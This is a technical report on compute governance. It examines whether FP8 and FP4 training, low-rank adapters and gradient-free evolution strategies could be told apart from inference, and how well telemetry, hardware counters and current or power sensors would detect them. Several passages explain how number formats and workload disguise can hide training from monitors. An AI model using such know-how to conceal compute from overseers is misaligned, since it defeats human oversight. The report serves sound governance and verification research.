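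Training and inference can both use FP8 and still differ too much in format. SKT trained A.X K2 in MXFP8, which has a scale for every 32 values, but generated with the released model's format, which has a scale for every 128 × 128 block. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* reports that rewards collapsed with this pairing even though SKT capped the importance ratios. In the paper's own tests, an MXFP8 training program agreed better with an MXFP8 generator than with a more precise BF16 one. The mismatch was 16% smaller, and the weights on the two sides were identical in every byte compared, so the remaining mismatch probably came from small differences in the activations. Using BF16 on both sides still gave the closest agreement. These were single runs of at most 60 steps, so they measure agreement between the programs, not the quality of the final model. *Towards Full Pipeline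 FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that other sources of instability remain when the formats match.

FP4 makes it harder to match training and inference. In *QUADS*, Zhuge, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated in NVFP4 and trained in BF16, and the reward collapsed after about 150 steps. They traced most of the mismatch to the activations. The two programs use copies of the same weights, so rounding them the same way gives the same result, but each program computes its own activations, and FP4 can magnify a tiny difference between them. With a scale of 1, an activation of 4.99 rounds to 4 and one of 5.01 rounds to 6.

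Their solution rounds the weights to FP4 during training but leaves the activations in BF16. It then corrects the worst activation errors during generation. It averaged 72.9% on four tests, compared with 73.2% for BF16 and 51.4% for the uncorrected method. Generation was 16% faster than in FP8.

Other results on FP4 conflict. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that NVFP4 training matched BF16 when generation used FP8 or BF16, but made no progress when generation also used NVFP4. Five months later, LMSYS used NVFP4 for both training and generation and got rewards close to those of BF16. It applied FP4 more cautiously, using it only in the experts, keeping the last 15% of layers and the backward pass in BF16, and giving each token's activations a separate scale. Matching the training format to the inference format can also improve the deployed model. In *QATFactory*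 (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 48.1% on five mathematics tests when its developers quantized it to NVFP4 after reinforcement learning in BF16, and 50.8% when they used NVFP4 during reinforcement learning. Each step also took 19% less time.

Models learn badly when training and serving formats differ, so developers have a reason to align them that is unrelated to concealment. The chips run inference for most of a reinforcement-learning run, and during that time a monitor would see the formats of a normal service. Training software is also adopting lower-precision formats. Anyscale, the company behind the SkyRL library, stores the training program's main working weights in FP8, which cuts weight memory per chip by 39–42%, while the optimizer state stays in BF16 or FP32. The documentation of verl, another library, describes an FP8 mode that includes the optimizer state.

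The chips that generate text differ from a normal service in one way, because they receive new weights after every update. This transfer can also use a serving format. NVIDIA's *FP8 Quantization in NeMo RL* explains that the training side can round the weights to MXFP8 before sending them, so each block of 32 weights takes 33 bytes instead of 64.

A rule against changing weights would cover reinforcement learning as a whole. It is less clear how a limit on computing would apply. In LMSYS's experiments, four chips only generated text and four only trained. If the limit counted only the training chips, half the hardware would fall outside it. If it also counted generation, a monitor would need to know what the operator did with the text, since the same chips could be answering customers or testing a finished model.

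### Small adapters on a frozen 4-bit model

LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged, so they can stay in 4 bits throughout training. For each weight matrix, it learns a correction called an adapter, which is the product of two thin matrices. A 7,168 × 2,048 weight matrix in one of DeepSeek-V3's experts has 14.7 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for that matrix has 16 × (7,168 + 2,048) weights, or about 147,000, which is 1% as many.

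| Stored for this one matrix | Size |
|---|---|
| Frozen weights in NVFP4 | 8.3 MB |
| Adapter with gradients, master weights and moments, at 16 bytes per weight | 2.4 MB |
| Full training at 16 bytes per weight | 235 MB |

Adapter training would thus need about 30% more memory for this matrix than NVFP4 inference, before counting activations. It also takes less arithmetic than full training. The backward pass still sends gradients through the frozen weights to earlier layers but does not compute gradients for those weights, so the large matrix needs two multiplications per token instead of three.

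Developers use this method on very large models. Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes reinforcement learning on a 744-billion-parameter model, in which a small BF16 adapter is trained on top of NVFP4 weights. The company had to add support for this combination to an existing library. An earlier method, QeRL, also trains adapters on an NVFP4 model and generates with the same 4-bit weights. According to Zhuge and colleagues, QeRL's multiplications run in 16 bits because the activations stay in BF16.

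Adapters do not remove the mismatch between generation and training. When Qi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train adapters of rank 32, training collapsed after about 600 steps in BF16 but remained stable in FP16.

A monitor could learn little about this workload from its number formats. It would find a large 4-bit model that never changes, 16-bit multiplications that an INT4 inference service would also perform, and a small amount of BF16 or FP32 data. A permitted service might hold the same kinds of data, since operators often serve one model with different adapters for different customers. Training still keeps some state in wide formats, but a monitor would have to find it in a small fraction of the memory.

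A rule that forbids changing a model's weights would need to state whether adding an adapter counts as a change. An adapter leaves the original weights the same but changes how the model behaves, and the developer can later merge the adapter into the weights. A rule aimed at the development of much more capable models might exempt small adapters, in which case the monitor would not need to detect them.

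### Training without gradients

Evolution strategies train a model using only forward passes. They need no saved activations or gradients, and they can train a model directly in the format used for inference. The program makes many slightly altered copies of the model, scores each one, and moves the weights towards the alterations that scored well. For example, it might try changing a weight of 1 to 1.1 and to 0.9. If these score 5 and 3, the average of the changes weighted by their scores is (0.1 × 5 − 0.1 × 3)/2 = 0.1, which is positive, so the weight should rise.

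The difficulty is cost, because a large model has many weights and each score reveals very little about any one of them. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, reduce the cost of each copy with a method called EGGROLL. Instead of altering every weight independently, it builds the alteration to a matrix W from two thin random matrices, A and B:

W + σ A Bᵀ/√r

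Here σ sets the size of the alteration and r is the number of columns in A and B. With r = 1, a 7,168 × 2,048 matrix needs 9,216 random numbers instead of 14.7 million. The chip can evaluate many copies together because they share the multiplication by W. All the chips can regenerate the random numbers from a common seed, so they exchange only scores. EGGROLL reached up to 91% of the speed of pure inference on the same hardware. The combined update can have a rank higher than r because it averages many different alterations.

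Sarkar and colleagues used the method to train a small recurrent language model from scratch using only integer arithmetic, mainly INT8. They tried populations of 2 to 1,048,576 copies. The best test loss was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer they trained in FP32 with ordinary gradients. This is weak evidence that the method can compete with normal training, because the two models had different designs and the transformer used a basic optimizer instead of AdamW. Both results are poor by current standards, as large language models get below 1 bit per byte.

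At the largest population size, one update needs at least 1,048,576 forward passes. The experiment used 16 pieces of text per update, and a gradient-based step on 16 pieces takes about as much arithmetic as 48 forward passes. Each update therefore takes at least 20,000 times as much arithmetic as a gradient-based one. Sarkar and colleagues found that pretraining needed large populations, so this extra arithmetic is not easy to avoid.

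Fine-tuning is less demanding than training from scratch because the model already has most of the relevant abilities. EGGROLL was competitive with a standard reinforcement-learning method at improving the reasoning of existing recurrent language models. Sarkar and colleagues also cite earlier work on fine-tuning language models with as few as two forward passes per update, which saves memory.

This kind of training could not be detected from operand formats. The INT8 experiment consists almost entirely of INT8 forward passes, like the inference services for which chipmakers first built INT8 hardware. It could run on a chip without the operations for a backward pass. The weights change between updates, but they can stay in a narrow format. A rule that defines training by its use of gradients would not cover the experiment, although it trained a language model from scratch. A rule based on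 changed weights or total computing would cover it. Each update takes 20,000 times the usual arithmetic, so a large pretraining run of this kind would far exceed any computing limit set for ordinary training.

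## The precision cues that remain and who could observe them

Evolution strategies can train a model with the same arithmetic as inference, but they need too much computation to be practical for large pretraining runs. Gradient-based training with FP8 or FP4 operands still handles numbers in six ways that are absent or much rarer in ordinary inference. Most of this happens inside the chip, so a monitor would have to read the memory or trace individual operations to observe it. The instruments researchers have tested for detecting training measure power, current and general activity, not number formats.

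### Wide state for every weight

Training keeps master weights and optimizer state so that small updates can add up, while inference with fixed weights needs neither. Published methods for shrinking this state, such as FlashOptim and ECO, did little harm to small models, but the largest FP8 and FP4 runs with published storage formats kept FP32 master weights.

A monitor would have to read the chip's memory, or the program that fills it, to confirm the number format. Basic telemetry reports only how much memory is in use, and training and serving can use the same amount. Training an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter takes 128 GB. Serving the same model in BF16 takes 16 GB for the weights, but a busy service could fill another 112 GB with attention data for its users' conversations, which also brings the total to 128 GB.

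### The update of every weight

After each training step, the optimizer reads the gradient, master weight and moments for every weight and writes new values. A service with fixed weights never does this. Permitted fine-tuning also does it, and the chips that generate text for reinforcement learning receive new weights after every update. An operator cannot remove the optimizer update without giving up gradient-based training. The operator can store the values in narrower formats, but the update arithmetic usually still runs in a wide format.

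The update is brief in a large run because many chips share the work. If 2,048 chips divided DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights evenly, each would update 328 million. With DeepSeek's storage formats, a chip moves about 22 bytes per weight to and from memory, or 7.2 GB. An A100, an older NVIDIA chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,555 GB per second, would need 4.6 milliseconds to move that data. The FP32 arithmetic, at 20 operations per weight, would take 0.3 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate.

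The arithmetic units therefore spend most of the update waiting for memory, and the chip draws less current than it does during matrix multiplication. A fast sensor on the power supply can detect this drop. The update would be harder to detect with a counter of FP32 activity, because it would raise the counter's average over 100 milliseconds by only about 0.3 percentage points, and the chip also does FP32 work during inference.

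### Repeated rounding of the weights

A training program that uses FP8 or FP4 operands has to round the weights again after each update, while an inference service can round them once. Many inference services also round their activations for every token, so to tell training from inference, a monitor would have to see the same weight matrices rounded repeatedly with different results.

An operation trace, which records each small program that runs on the chip, could show the repetition. However, the chips that generate text for reinforcement learning may have to round each new set of weights, so they can produce a similar trace without computing any gradients.

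Training with BF16 operands reduces this step to a conversion from FP32 to BF16. This slows training substantially on chips with FP4 units, but the slowdown can be negligible on the older Hopper chips.

### Scales along two directions

Blocks have to follow the direction of summation, and the weight gradient sums the activations along a different dimension from the forward pass. Training with block scales therefore needs a second rounded version of the activations, while inference needs only the forward version.

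FP8 training can avoid the regrouping by using one scale for a whole tensor, as SKT did for A.X K1, but FP4 has too little range for that. Square blocks also avoid the regrouping for weights, but they are riskier for gradients. When DeepSeek tested them in the backward pass, training diverged even in FP8.

A developer can also use FP4 only in the forward pass and keep the backward pass in BF16, as LMSYS did in reinforcement learning, but this loses most of the speedup. If FP4 is four times as fast as BF16 and the forward pass is a third of the arithmetic, the total time falls to 1/12 + 2/3, or 75% of the BF16 time, compared with 25% if both passes used FP4.

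A monitor could recognize the second grouping from an operation trace or from the layout of data in memory, but either one would also reveal a lot about the operator's software.

### Stochastic rounding

FP4 training often rounds gradients stochastically. Inference computes no gradients and has little use for stochastic rounding, so its frequent use on an AI chip would be good evidence of training.

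Its absence would mean little, because DeepSeek-V3's FP8 recipe does not use it and the Mosaic recipe for FP4 got a lower loss with another method.

On chips with dedicated instructions for stochastic rounding, such as Blackwell and MI300, a trace of individual instructions could reveal its use. Stochastic rounding would be harder to recognize in a program that implements it by adding random noise before ordinary rounding.

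### Wide gradient sums

A gradient sum combines many small contributions, and a narrow format would lose some of them. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gave this as the reason training needed at least FP16, or a mixture of FP16 and FP32. The operands have since become narrower, but many recipes still add up gradients in FP32.

Training and inference both use FP32 sums inside each matrix multiplication, but training also keeps an FP32 array of gradient sums, with one entry for every weight, often across several batches. Evidence is mixed on whether these sums need FP32. Classic mixed precision stores gradients in 16 bits, but Nemotron 3 Ultra diverged after NVIDIA switched the gradient sums of its output layer to BF16.

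A monitor who could read the memory would see the array. A network tap might give a hint, because chips that train together exchange gradients. A full set of gradients for DeepSeek-V3 takes 1.3 TB in BF16 and 2.7 TB in FP32. But to infer the format from the traffic, the monitor would need to know the model's size and how the operator had divided it among the chips. The traffic can also be in a narrower format than the sums, as in DeepSeek-V4.

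| Cue | Does ordinary inference have it? | Published alternative and its cost | Where a monitor could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide state for every weight | no | 24-bit master weights and 8-bit moments, with no measurable loss in small tests | memory contents |
| Wide-format update of all weights | no, but permitted fine-tuning does | narrower storage, but gradient-based training still has to rewrite the weights | supply current, operation trace |
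| Repeated rounding of the weights | only when loading new weights | BF16 operands, which give up the speed of FP8 or FP4 | operation trace |
| Scales along two directions | no | one scale per tensor in FP8; in FP4, a BF16 backward pass that gives up most of the speed | operation trace, memory layout |
| Stochastic rounding | rarely | not needed in FP8; other methods in FP4, some with lower loss | instruction trace |
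| Wide gradient sums | no | 16-bit gradients, common in older recipes but unstable in one layer of Nemotron 3 Ultra | memory contents, possibly network traffic |

The update of all the weights is the only cue in the table that a sensor outside the chip has detected. It is also the hardest to remove. But a sensor that detects the update does not necessarily detect its number format.

### What basic telemetry records

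NVIDIA chips continuously report measurements of their own activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine of them: processor utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the chip and its host computer. None of these directly reports the number format. Reading them once per second caused no measurable slowdown.

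The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, using 30-second windows from about 1,400 runs on nine GPU models. It detected 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others. Disguise lowered some detection rates. Even without disguise, about three quarters of the alarms would be false if only 1 window in 100 contained training. A monitor could reduce false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row, unless the errors all came from the same unusual service.

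Number formats still affect these measurements indirectly. If a program stores its data in half as many bits, it performs twice as many operations for each byte it moves. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether this ratio of operations to bytes could identify training without timing data. They ran 286 non-training workloads on an H100, including 18 with different quantization, and 101 fell within the range they had measured for FP32 training. Language models processing prompts in FP32 came especially close to training. The ratio is therefore a poor cue, and changing the number format can move a workload into or out of the range.

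All these readings come from software that the operator may control. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future chips will protect the readings from tampering. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), today's chips do not, and even the H100 has no built-in tamper-proof log. The paper proposes sending the chip timed tasks, such as large matrix multiplications, and inferring from the response times how busy it is. This method does not rely on the chip's own reports, but it measures utilization and cannot identify the number format of the other work on the chip.

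### Counters that separate number formats

More detailed counters can record which arithmetic units a program uses. NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, a tool that helps developers speed up their code, measures each small program on the chip separately. Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE, a system that identifies inference workloads from 24 Nsight Compute counters, adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*, the overhead depends heavily on the number and type of measurements, so a monitor who needed only a few to observe number formats might slow the job less.

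NVIDIA's *Profiling*, part of the documentation for its data-centre monitoring software DCGM, describes counters that run continuously at low overhead. They report separate activity levels for the FP64, FP32 and FP16 units, though the FP32 figure also includes integer work. They report only one combined figure for the tensor cores, which perform most matrix multiplications in AI. A monitor who saw 90% tensor activity would know that the chip was multiplying matrices, but not whether the operands were in BF16, FP8 or FP4.

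Another lightweight tool, GPM, works on Hopper and later chips. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes using it for four weeks on a working cluster with 208 H100s. GPM reports integer, double-precision and half-precision tensor activity, plus an overall figure, but has no category for FP8 or FP4. If the overall figure includes those formats, subtracting the named categories from it would show roughly how much tensor work used other formats, but would not separate FP8 from FP4.

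The *DCGM Metrics Reference* from Harvard's Kempner Institute lists finer counters, including separate ones for INT8, for FP8, and for FP16 and BF16 combined. It marks them "if available", and NVIDIA's *Profiling* does not list them.

| Tool | Reported burden | Tensor-core formats it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Basic telemetry | no measurable slowdown | none |
| DCGM, as in NVIDIA's *Profiling* | low | none, one combined figure |
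| DCGM, as in the Kempner Institute's reference | not given | 16-bit, INT8 and FP8, among others, if available |
| GPM | light enough for continuous use | integer, double and half precision |
| Nsight Compute, as used in WAVE | 1,200–5,300% extra running time | can measure individual programs in detail |

The public documentation does not establish that any of the lighter tools can distinguish FP8 from FP4. Chipmakers already provide counters for other kinds of tensor operation, so adding a separate one for FP4 would be a small change. It could help a monitor check a declaration or count operations, but it would not distinguish training from inference, since both now use FP4.

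The lighter tools also lack the time resolution to isolate a brief update. Both DCGM and GPM need at least 100 milliseconds between readings, and DCGM reads once per second by default. On some chips DCGM cannot collect every counter at once, so it alternates between groups and estimates the rest. Changes in clock speed cause further errors. Two of GPM's utilization figures differed from Nsight Compute's by an average of 28 and 9 percentage points. Wassermann and colleagues reduced these differences to about 2 and 1 points by correcting for clock speed.

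NVIDIA also limits access to these counters by requiring administrator privileges on current systems. A cloud provider with those privileges could read the counters, but an outside inspector would depend on the provider or on a protected reporting system that today's chips do not have.

### Power and supply current

A power meter outside the chip does not rely on the operator's software, but it cannot read the number format. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy of matrix multiplications on an A100. Other things equal, an FP32 operation took 13.5 times as much energy as an INT8 operation. The values in the matrices also changed the energy by a factor of about 1.9.

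A chip drawing 200 watts above its idle level could be performing 10 trillion FP32 operations per second at 20 picojoules each, or 100 trillion FP16 operations per second at 2 picojoules each. Both rates are possible on an A100, and a power meter would show the same reading for either one.

This also weakens an argument based on energy per token. Rahman and Tajdari point out that training does three times as much computation per token as inference and therefore takes about three times as much energy. The energy ratio holds if both use the same formats. On an A100, three INT8 operations take less than a quarter of the energy of one FP32 operation, so a difference in format can outweigh the difference between training and inference.

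Knowing the format would make a power reading more informative. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much undeclared computation a power meter could fail to rule out when the declared work runs in FP16, as a fraction of all the FP16 operations the chip, an A100, could perform in the same period. Their upper bound is 1.16 if the undeclared work may use INT8, and 0.66 if the monitor knows that it uses FP16. The bound can exceed 1 because the A100's peak rate is twice as high in INT8 as in FP16.

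They consider the FP16 assumption reasonable for frontier training, which they expect to use 16-bit operands. The assumption is plausible for the A100, which has no FP8 or FP4 units. It does not extend to chips that have them, now that NVIDIA has pretrained a 550-billion-parameter model mostly with FP4 operands.

Fast measurements of current give better evidence about the type of work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI computation with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. The optimizer update was the most distinctive part of training, and appeared as a short dip in current with mostly low-frequency fluctuations. Disguising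 the workload lowered some detection rates here too.

The dip does not show that the master weights are in FP32. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, while a 14-billion-parameter model needs 224 GB at the classic 16 bytes per parameter. Gargiulo and Kulp fully fine-tuned models of up to 21 billion parameters on a single H200, so at least the larger runs must have used fewer bytes per parameter or kept some of the training state outside the chip's memory. The dip comes from a long pass through memory with little arithmetic. Storing the state at lower precision would shorten the dip, because there would be fewer bytes to move, but would not necessarily remove it.

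Dividing the update among many chips would also shorten the dip. In the DeepSeek-V3 example above, each chip needs less than 5 milliseconds, compared with tens of milliseconds for one chip updating a whole model of several billion parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp did not test a cluster, and their inference workloads only processed prompts, without generating text. Their accuracy may therefore differ for a real service or a large training run.

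### Checking current against a declaration

A monitor can also check whether the current matches the work the operator declared, without deciding whether it looks like training. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using an H200 and a 168-million-parameter language model. Kimpson trained the check only on recordings of declared work (text generation, prompt processing and idle time). It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained a complete training step. In recordings from a separate day, it detected all 188 scored episodes of training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

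An alarm means the work is undeclared, not that it is training. The check also flagged non-AI programs and training runs that discarded every update and so never changed the model. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the reference recordings, the check flagged all prompt processing. This suggests that an honest operator who switched a service from BF16 to FP4 might set off alarms until the monitor recorded the new version, though Kimpson did not test a change of format.

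Facility-level power meters are slower but do not need a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues simulated a meter that detects the regular alternation of computation and communication, about once per second, in a large training run. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Disguising the runs again lowered the detection rate in some cases. Other programs with a similar cycle can also trigger the meter.

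### What the studies leave unknown about precision

None of these detection studies compared the same training run in BF16, FP8 and FP4. Gargiulo and Kulp included matrix multiplications in FP16, BF16 and INT8, but only as examples of non-AI work, and they do not state the formats of their language-model workloads. Rahman and Tajdari varied quantization in some inference tests but not in training. The simulated data centre has no setting for number format.

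It is therefore unknown how well a detector trained on 16-bit runs would recognize FP8 or FP4 training. The weight update might become easier to see, because it could take up a larger share of each training step. Suppose the update takes 5% of the time of a BF16 step on one chip. If FP4 doubles the speed of everything else and the stored state stays the same, the update's share rises to 5/(5 + 47.5), or 9.5%.

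FP4 training also spends more time finding scales, rounding values and rearranging data, which could produce other dips in current and make the update less distinctive. The matrix multiplications may draw a different amount of power too. The studies do not show which effect would be larger.

A detector might also mistake a new 4-bit inference service for training because its timing or power use differed from the 16-bit services in the detector's training data. A direct test would be to train and serve one model on the same chip in each of the three formats, and measure how often the detector misses training or raises a false alarm. Until someone does this, the published accuracy figures are evidence that training can be detected by its physical effects, but not that those effects stay the same when precision changes.

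### Counting operations by format

Counters for each number format could still measure how many operations a workload used, as Heim and colleagues noted, which would help enforce limits on computation. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A monitor who knows only how long the chips were busy also needs the number format to estimate the number of operations, because chips can perform more operations per second in narrower formats.

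NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a peak rate of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in BF16, not counting the speedup from skipping zeros. The rate doubles in FP8 and doubles again in FP4. At peak, 10,000 chips perform 2.25 × 10¹⁹ BF16 operations per second, so 10²⁶ operations take 4.4 million seconds, or 51 days. The last column assumes that the chips average 40% of their peak rate.

| Operand format | Peak operations per second per chip | Time for 10²⁶ operations at peak | Time at 40% of peak |
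|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 51 days | 129 days |
| FP8 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 26 days | 64 days |
| FP4 | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days | 32 days |

Training runs mix formats. If 15% of the operations stay in BF16 and the rest use FP4, a run at peak rates takes 0.15 × 51 + 0.85 × 13, or about 19 days. Narrow formats may also fall further short of their peaks. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues reached 79% of the peak rate in FP16 but 49% in INT8, so INT8 was 1.25 times as fast as FP16 instead of twice as fast.

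Suppose a monitor has only the combined tensor counter and sees 10,000 B200s running at about half their peak rate for 40 days. The chips would have performed 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations if all the work was in BF16, 7.8 × 10²⁵ if it was in FP8, and 1.6 × 10²⁶ if it was in FP4. Only the FP4 total exceeds the threshold. A separate counter for each format would show whether the actual total did.

The count would include inference as well as training, so a high total would not show that the operator had trained a model. A low total would be more informative, because chips that together performed fewer than 10²⁶ operations cannot have carried out a training run of that size by themselves. Without separate counters, the monitor could still get an upper limit by assuming all the work was in FP4, but that limit could be four times the true number.
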